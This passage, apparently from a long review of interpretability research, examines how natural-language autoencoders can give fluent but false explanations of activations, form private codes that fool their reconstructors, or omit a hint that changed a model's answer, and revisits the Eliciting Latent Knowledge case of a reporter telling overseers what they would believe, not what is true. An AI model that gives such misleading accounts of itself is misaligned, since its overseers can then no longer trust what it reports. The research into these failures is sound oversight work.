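| Swapped NLA | "cat" | "dog" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The swapped NLA translates the activation (1, 0) into the word "cat", and its reconstructor turns "cat" back into (1, 0). Both NLAs therefore reconstruct every activation perfectly, but a person who reads the swapped explanations will always name the wrong animal.

The general proof replaces the swap with any one-to-one relabelling σ of texts. The new verbaliser writes σ(z) where the old one wrote z, and the new reconstructor applies the reverse relabelling σ⁻¹ before doing what the old one did. For any activation h,

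new reconstruction = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

where AV is the original verbaliser and AR the original reconstructor. The relabelling cancels out, just as A⁻¹A did when a change of coordinates left a model's token scores alone. Putnam's permutation argument uses a similar freedom to reinterpret words.

The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs swap words. In practice, NLAs that reconstruct activations well could still tend to produce readable text. But something other than the reconstruction score has to tie the word "dog" to dogs.

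### What ties the words to their ordinary meanings

The verbaliser's words are tied to their ordinary meanings mainly because it could already write English, and the reconstructor could already read it, before NLA training. The warm start then teaches both models to connect activations with Claude's summaries, and the KL penalty penalises the verbaliser for departing from what it learned there. If both models suddenly swapped "dog" and "cat", the reconstruction score would stay the same, but the verbaliser would incur this penalty.

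Starting from a language model does not always keep the text readable. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained increased.

These safeguards preserve the verbaliser's habits, accurate or not. Claude writes its summaries from the source text without seeing the activation, so the warm start teaches the verbaliser what a reader would expect the activation to contain. If Claude's summaries are implausible, as in Zhang and Turner's experiment, the penalty helps keep the verbaliser's text implausible too.

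Researchers can test whether the two parts of an NLA have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it doesn't depend much on exact wording or order. These tests can't detect false statements, because paraphrasing or translating a false claim doesn't make it true. The "mouse" edit is better evidence that the two parts haven't swapped the meanings of words, since the researchers chose the new words for their ordinary meanings and the model's rhymes often changed to match.

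Denamganaï tested a reconstructor from one NLA on explanations from another. On explanations of Qwen's activations, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true from false accounts of a conversation as well as Qwen's did. On explanations of Gemma's activations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts kept their original wording, so Gemma's NLA may use some conventions specific to it.

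Dingeto found much clearer private codes in small models trained on template stories, where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on false wording. In the affected parts of the explanations, the original reconstructor depended on 53–89% of the claims, while an independent one depended on only 8–23%. So private codes can arise under ordinary training, even if they explain little of the confabulation in the released NLAs.

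### The right conversation but the wrong details

Even if the words keep their ordinary meanings, an explanation may be too vague or inaccurate to be useful. Denamganaï tested identification (recognising the conversation an explanation came from) separately from discrimination (telling a true account of that conversation from a similar false one).

Denamganaï got the activations by running Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of people's chats with ChatGPT. A language model wrote short accounts of each conversation. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one claim, for example "trademark" to "copyright", and up to eight more by changing two. Another language model, the judge, read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that the explanation supported. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, so guessing gives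 0.5.

The wording of the accounts can give away the answer, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with an explanation from a different conversation. The gain measures how much the right evidence adds:

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

The results for Qwen, with the accounts in their original wording, were:

| Evidence the judge reads | Identification score | Discrimination score | Discrimination score with the wrong evidence | Discrimination gain |
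|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The judge's discrimination gain was 26% with the NLA for Gemma-3-12B. The explanations are thus good for identifying the right conversation but help little in choosing between two similar descriptions of it. This fits the training, which never requires an explanation to rule out a false alternative.

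The result for the transcript was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only those false accounts that a judge with the transcript had rejected. The verbaliser's input may also partly explain its poor result. It received one activation from near the end of the conversation, and that vector may not have encoded words such as "trademark". A linear probe on the same activation did little better, with a gain of 17% that mostly disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account.

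### The missing hint

In another experiment, the activation did contain the information. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If Qwen chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also gave hints that pointed to the answer Qwen would have chosen anyway. The transcripts with hints look alike in both cases, so the run without a hint is needed to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

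Linear probes partly separated the two cases, with AUROC scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. The gain from reading them was at most 8%.

This is a failure of coverage, because the verbaliser left out something that a simple probe could find. An activation oracle did no better with Gemma, although Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text, not whether there was a hint. The test also used only one position in each prompt, so an explanation from another token might have mentioned the hint.

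### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward misses some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation "horizontal" rules out the last two. The reconstructor must still guess a single vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation therefore earns no reward, even though it halves the number of possibilities.

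Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), halfway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", which makes (1, 0) the best guess and reduces the expected error. The reward, averaged over many noise levels, reflects how well the explanation narrows down the possible activations.

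Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that the source contradicted or didn't support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were about as useful as before for answering questions about the source, and they contained fewer writing errors, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check claims against the source either. The relabelling argument also applies to it, because a reconstructor could undo a swap of words before removing the noise.

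### More layers and a check on facts

Bazzani and Mossing found that looking at a single layer can miss information. For six secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B named the word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer. They therefore gave the verbaliser both activations from 28 layers and a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still reconstructed only the layer 24 activation.

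They also added a short final stage of training, in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate but made the NLA less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The check also covers only claims about the text, so it can't establish whether the target model really plans a rhyme or suspects a test, which is what people most want to learn from an NLA.

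The changes improved results on most of the tests, but not on the one that checked whether a misleading hint had caused an answer. Descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems improved early in training, then became less useful even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have dropped useful details in favour of others that helped to rebuild the activation.

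### Training the network to be easier to translate

The other repairs change the translator, while Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target network. It trains the target so that small linear predictors can read chosen facts from its activations. In the template stories, independent probes could then read these facts perfectly. New NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. RECAP increased the model's text-prediction loss by only 0.001 nats.

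The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. Probes reliably detected the chosen content, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44–46% of the time, and almost never for an ordinary version of the model. The probes could still be used to check the text, ranking the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited explanations to contain lies that would still reconstruct well, the probes still detected the lies.

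RECAP ties the words to the facts without relying on the reconstruction score. But developers have to choose those facts before training, so they give up the main advantage of an NLA, that its explanations can include something nobody thought to look for. The method also can't explain an existing network unless its developers train it further, which changes the activations they wanted to understand.

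## Do human concepts cover what networks represent?

An explanation in ordinary language can use only concepts that people have. If a network divides up the world differently, a mapping into human concepts may distort what the network represents or omit part of it, however well researchers train the mapping. Whether networks organise things as people do is a separate question from whether they also represent things for which people have no concept. For example, a network could group animals exactly as people do and still recognise patterns in chess that no player has noticed.

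### The odd one out

Psychologists often study how people organise concepts by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the leaf from a lizard, a leaf and a dog treats the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. To give a network the same test, researchers compute the dot product of the network's activations for each pair of pictures and treat the picture outside the highest-scoring pair as the network's choice.

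Suppose the activations have one coordinate for being an animal and one for green, patterned texture. The lizard is (1, 2), the leaf (0, 2) and the dog (1, 0). The dot product is 4 for the lizard and the leaf, 1 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the leaf and the dog, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out. If we triple the first coordinate, the dot product for the lizard and the dog rises to 9 while the one for the lizard and the leaf stays at 4, so the network picks the leaf instead. The original activations already distinguished animals from plants, but gave the distinction too little weight.

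*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in real networks. The study used 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. The choices of SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, matched people's 44% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Fitting one linear map with an offset to its activations raised agreement to 62%. No model could exceed about 67%, because people disagree with one another. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already shown that such a map also improves agreement on pictures it was not fitted to, so the improvement does not come only from memorising people's choices.

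Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the adjusted SigLIP to label ten million sets of three photographs and trained other image networks to match the labels. They tested these networks on new judgements from 473 people:

| The three pictures | Two networks before | Networks after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three broad categories | 36% (ViT-B), 57% (DINOv2) | 66–69% | 62% |
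| All from one category | 46% (ViT-B), 58% (DINOv2) | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70% (CapPa), 94% (ViT-L) | Up to 93% | 89% |

The networks could exceed the scores in the last column because those compare one person, who may have unusual opinions, with the majority. The largest gains came on broad categories. Before the training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. Two Google models trained on both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image networks before the training.

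The result for SigLIP supports a global mapping, since a single linear map for all pictures recovered much of how people group objects. The results for the other networks are weaker evidence on this point, because the training changed the networks themselves.

### Animals, cages and mesh

Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reasons by fitting one small set of dimensions to people's choices and another to 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. The method allowed no negative values and favoured dimensions that apply to few objects. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

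The similarities between objects for humans and for the network had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched dimensions reached 0.80. But most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, such as food or an animal, while more of the network's dimensions concerned how an object looks or mixed the two. Other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

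The closest matches between human and network dimensions were also less exact than they seemed. One human dimension was high for animals in general, but its counterpart in the network was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would have labelled both dimensions "animal". Mahner and colleagues found the difference only by comparing the network with people. Their other tests, in which they generated images to maximise the network's dimensions and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds, had mostly supported the labels.

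Language models' representations may be closer to people's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an odd-one-out experiment in which Du and colleagues compared people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, that aligned strongly with the human dimensions. However, the experiment used the models' answers rather than their activations, and a language model can answer as people would without representing lizards and dogs as similar at any particular layer.

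### Robins and penguins

People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested over 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

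In the best layers, the models scored about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues also compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was weak, below 0.2 for most models, though one version of BERT reached 0.38.

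This is weak evidence that the models lack typicality. Cosines depend on the coordinates used, and the closeness of "robin" to the word "bird" may reflect how people use the two words. A probe trained on typicality ratings might do better, just as agreement about pictures was higher with a linear map than with the original dot products.

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models group things. They scored each grouping by

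L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is how many bits the cluster C reveals about which item X is, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster. Eight items in two clusters of four give I = 1 bit, because learning the cluster halves the number of possible items. Four clusters of two give 2 bits but usually smaller distances. Lower values of L are better, and the models' clusters always had lower values than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models favour compression, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

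However, the comparison favours the models. D measures distances between embeddings, and k-means chooses its clusters to keep these distances small. Human categories were not chosen that way, so they would probably look inefficient even if the embeddings contained all the meaning that people care about.

### What people say about ravens

Psychologists have also collected lists of the properties people associate with words, such as "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" for "raven". If a model can predict these properties from a word's embedding, many researchers conclude that the embedding contains them. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) challenges this inference.

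They predicted three such datasets from BERT's input embeddings. One lists 2,526 properties for 541 nouns, and another rates words on 62 scales such as taste and brightness. For the lists, they used F1, which is 1 if the ten highest-ranked properties match people's answers perfectly. For the ratings, they used a rank correlation. Then they ran the same method on altered data:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
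| Real property lists | 0.25 |
| The same lists predicted from themselves | 0.27 |
| Lists with random categories ("raven" might be a fruit) | 0.23 |
| Lists of random properties | 0.10 |
| Real ratings | 0.74 |
| Nonsense ratings, based on differences in word length | 0.71 |

Even with perfect information, the method scored only 0.27, partly because two thirds of the properties occur with just one noun and so can't be learned from other nouns. A low score therefore doesn't show that the embeddings lack the properties, and the nonsense ratings show that a high score can be just as misleading.

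Some of these controls are less damaging than they look. Replacing "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" leaves most of what people said about ravens intact, since each noun has about 13 properties on average. The nonsense ratings probably scored well because the scale names have the same lengths for every word, so predicting roughly the same ranking each time is enough. A better measure, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that the predictions preserve, did separate the real ratings (56%) from the nonsense ones (30%). Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method detects similar geometry in embeddings and human data but does not identify which properties produce it.

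### Recognising a pattern without naming it

Property lists require people to put their concepts into words. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) avoided this by testing whether people could recognise what a unit of an image network responds to, whether or not they could name it. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments. Each trial showed nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly or not at all. The participant then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine.

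The units were either single neurons or directions from dictionary learning. To find a comparable direction for each neuron, the researchers took the 300 pictures that activated the neuron most, learned ten directions from the activations of its layer, and chose the one that was most often the strongest. They used 80 neurons in each network. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
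|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with subjects controlled | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with subjects controlled | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The first experiment was flawed because, if the contrasting pictures all showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey without finding the pattern. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrasting pictures with subjects similar to those in the strongly activating pictures, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

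The directions were easier to recognise than neurons in every experiment, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But the trials tested only whether the strongest examples look alike. The dimension that included cages and mesh could have passed such a test if its top pictures were all animals.

### Whose concepts?

These comparisons treat people's answers as a standard, but people don't all have the same concepts. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, reviews evidence that people disagree about what defines a concept and which things fall under it, mostly without realising it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes how some languages have many colour terms and others only a few, so they split the same range of colours into different categories.

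One person's judgements also change with context. A dog and a lizard belong together when the third item is a leaf, but the lizard is the odd one out when the third item is a cat. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context, as well as differences between people and cultures.

A global mapping into "human concepts" therefore has to target the concepts of a particular group of people, perhaps in a particular situation. To measure how much this matters for a given concept, Durstewitz proposes asking many people to write down what they associate with it and using a language model to turn each answer into an embedding. The average distance between the embeddings shows how widely people share the concept. This measure depends on how a network represents similarity, so it can't serve as an independent standard for judging networks.

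### Concepts that people did not have

Even if a network groups everything as people do, it may make further distinctions that people don't. Räz points out that methods which search for a fixed list of concepts can never find one that isn't on the list. Letting people inspect examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because they tend to see concepts they already have. He suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane.

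The best-known search for new concepts used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for vectors in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a vector only if it met two conditions:

- Another network could learn the concept from example positions.
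- AlphaZero's games accounted for the vector better than games between people did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. All four improved after studying AlphaZero's choices in such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

The study had only four players, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from practice or from learning AlphaZero's general style. A player could also find the right moves using a different idea from the one the vector represents. And because the researchers discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, the study leaves open whether AlphaZero also has concepts that no person could grasp. It does show that people can learn concepts they previously lacked. A readable mapping could include such concepts if its users were taught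 them.

### New words for machine concepts

The chess concepts had example positions but no names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. They compare interpretability to communication between groups with different concepts. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to be informative.

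One way to teach a language model a new word is to add one embedding to its vocabulary and train only that embedding. The training examples are requests that contain the word, paired with answers that show the concept. In demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt et al., 2025) extended this to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant. Since a fluent definition may be wrong, they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Some definitions passed. The model also suggested what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which made no sense to people but affected its answers much as the new word did.

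This test is stricter than asking whether a definition sounds right, a check that would not catch the false details in NLA explanations. But it compares effects on behaviour, and two phrases can have similar effects without meaning the same thing. Training could also find an embedding that produces the desired answers through a mechanism the model would never normally use, so a word that produces them may not name a concept the model already had. The experiments also began with concepts that people could already describe, such as short or flattering answers, so they mostly gave new names to familiar concepts. The chess study did find candidates for new concepts, but it did not name them.

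### The diamond in the vault

A familiar word can also be hard to translate if nothing inside the network corresponds to it directly. In philosophy, the ontology of a theory or model is the set of things that exist according to it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu ask how to get answers in human terms from a network whose ontology may differ from ours.

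"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, learns to predict what the vault's cameras will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the predictor's activations could still represent the theft.

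People can train the reporter only on labels that they supply themselves. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on cases that people judge correctly:

| What happens | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a picture in its place | "No" | "Yes" |

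If the last case appeared in training, people would label it "yes" and so reward the wrong reporter. The truth probes have a similar problem, since they may track what a speaker accepts rather than what is true.

The translating reporter is harder to find when the predictor's ontology differs from ours. If the predictor represents atoms and light instead of objects, this reporter has to identify which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond. The other reporter needs only a model of human judgement, which might be simpler. For each proposal to penalise reporters for complexity or heavy computation, Christiano and colleagues could describe a network on which it would fail.

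These failures are thought experiments that show what could happen, not what usually does. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, but trained networks may be much easier to translate, as the results on pictures of animals and plants suggest. Some questions also have no clear answer in any ontology, such as whether the diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its atoms one by one. Christiano and colleagues ask for correct answers only in cases that are not ambiguous in this way.

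### When a translation has to exist

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the problem from the other side, by asking which concepts any accurate model must be able to express. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents who agree on the probabilities of everything they can observe but explain these observations with different hidden variables, called latents. Call the agents Alice and Bob, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe. Alice's variable A is certain to be a function of Bob's variable B under two conditions:

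- Redundancy: A can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
- Mediation: once B is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix B, by mediation, and A is a function of each of them, by redundancy. So A must be independent of itself when B is fixed. This is possible only if A has a single value for each value of B, which means that B determines A.

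Suppose each observation consists of a photograph and a sound recording of one animal, which is equally likely to be a dog or a cat. Either is enough to identify the animal. The photographs also vary in brightness. Alice's variable is "dog or cat", while Bob uses a code with four values:

| Bob's code | What it stands for | Alice's variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog, bright photograph | Dog |
| 2 | Dog, dim photograph | Dog |
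| 3 | Cat, bright photograph | Cat |
| 4 | Cat, dim photograph | Cat |

Bob may have no single variable for "dog", but his code determines whether the animal is one. Alice may not be able to translate "bright", however, because the recording contains no information about brightness, so this variable isn't redundant. Bob could have used a code with only two values, one for each species. That code would account for everything the photograph and the recording have in common, but it could not express "bright".

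A variable that is both redundant and a mediator is a natural latent. If Alice and Bob each have one for the same observations, each can translate the other's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee a translation. Their results also tolerate small errors. One bound of this kind is

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

The left side is our remaining uncertainty about A when we know B. The right side adds up the failures of mediation and redundancy. If one recording in a hundred sounds like the wrong animal, the last term is about 0.08 bits and the others can be zero. Bob's variable might then be "sounds like a dog", which matches Alice's "dog" 99% of the time.

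This is the most precise argument that different minds should share some concepts, and it could help explain why separately trained networks agree about broad categories. It is harder to apply to an actual network, because the network's predictions don't exactly match a person's and someone has to decide how to divide the observations into parts. The activations at any one layer also may not contain all the variables needed for mediation. Finally, the theorem proves that a function exists but not that it is simple, and a function as complicated as a lookup table would be of little use as a translation.

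The need for redundancy also limits which concepts the argument covers. Being a dog shows in an animal's shape, sound and behaviour, so "dog" is a good candidate. The theft of the diamond may leave only one faint trace, or none that the cameras record. If so, the theorem does not guarantee that the predictor's variables can express "the diamond is gone", the fact the vault's owner most needs to know.
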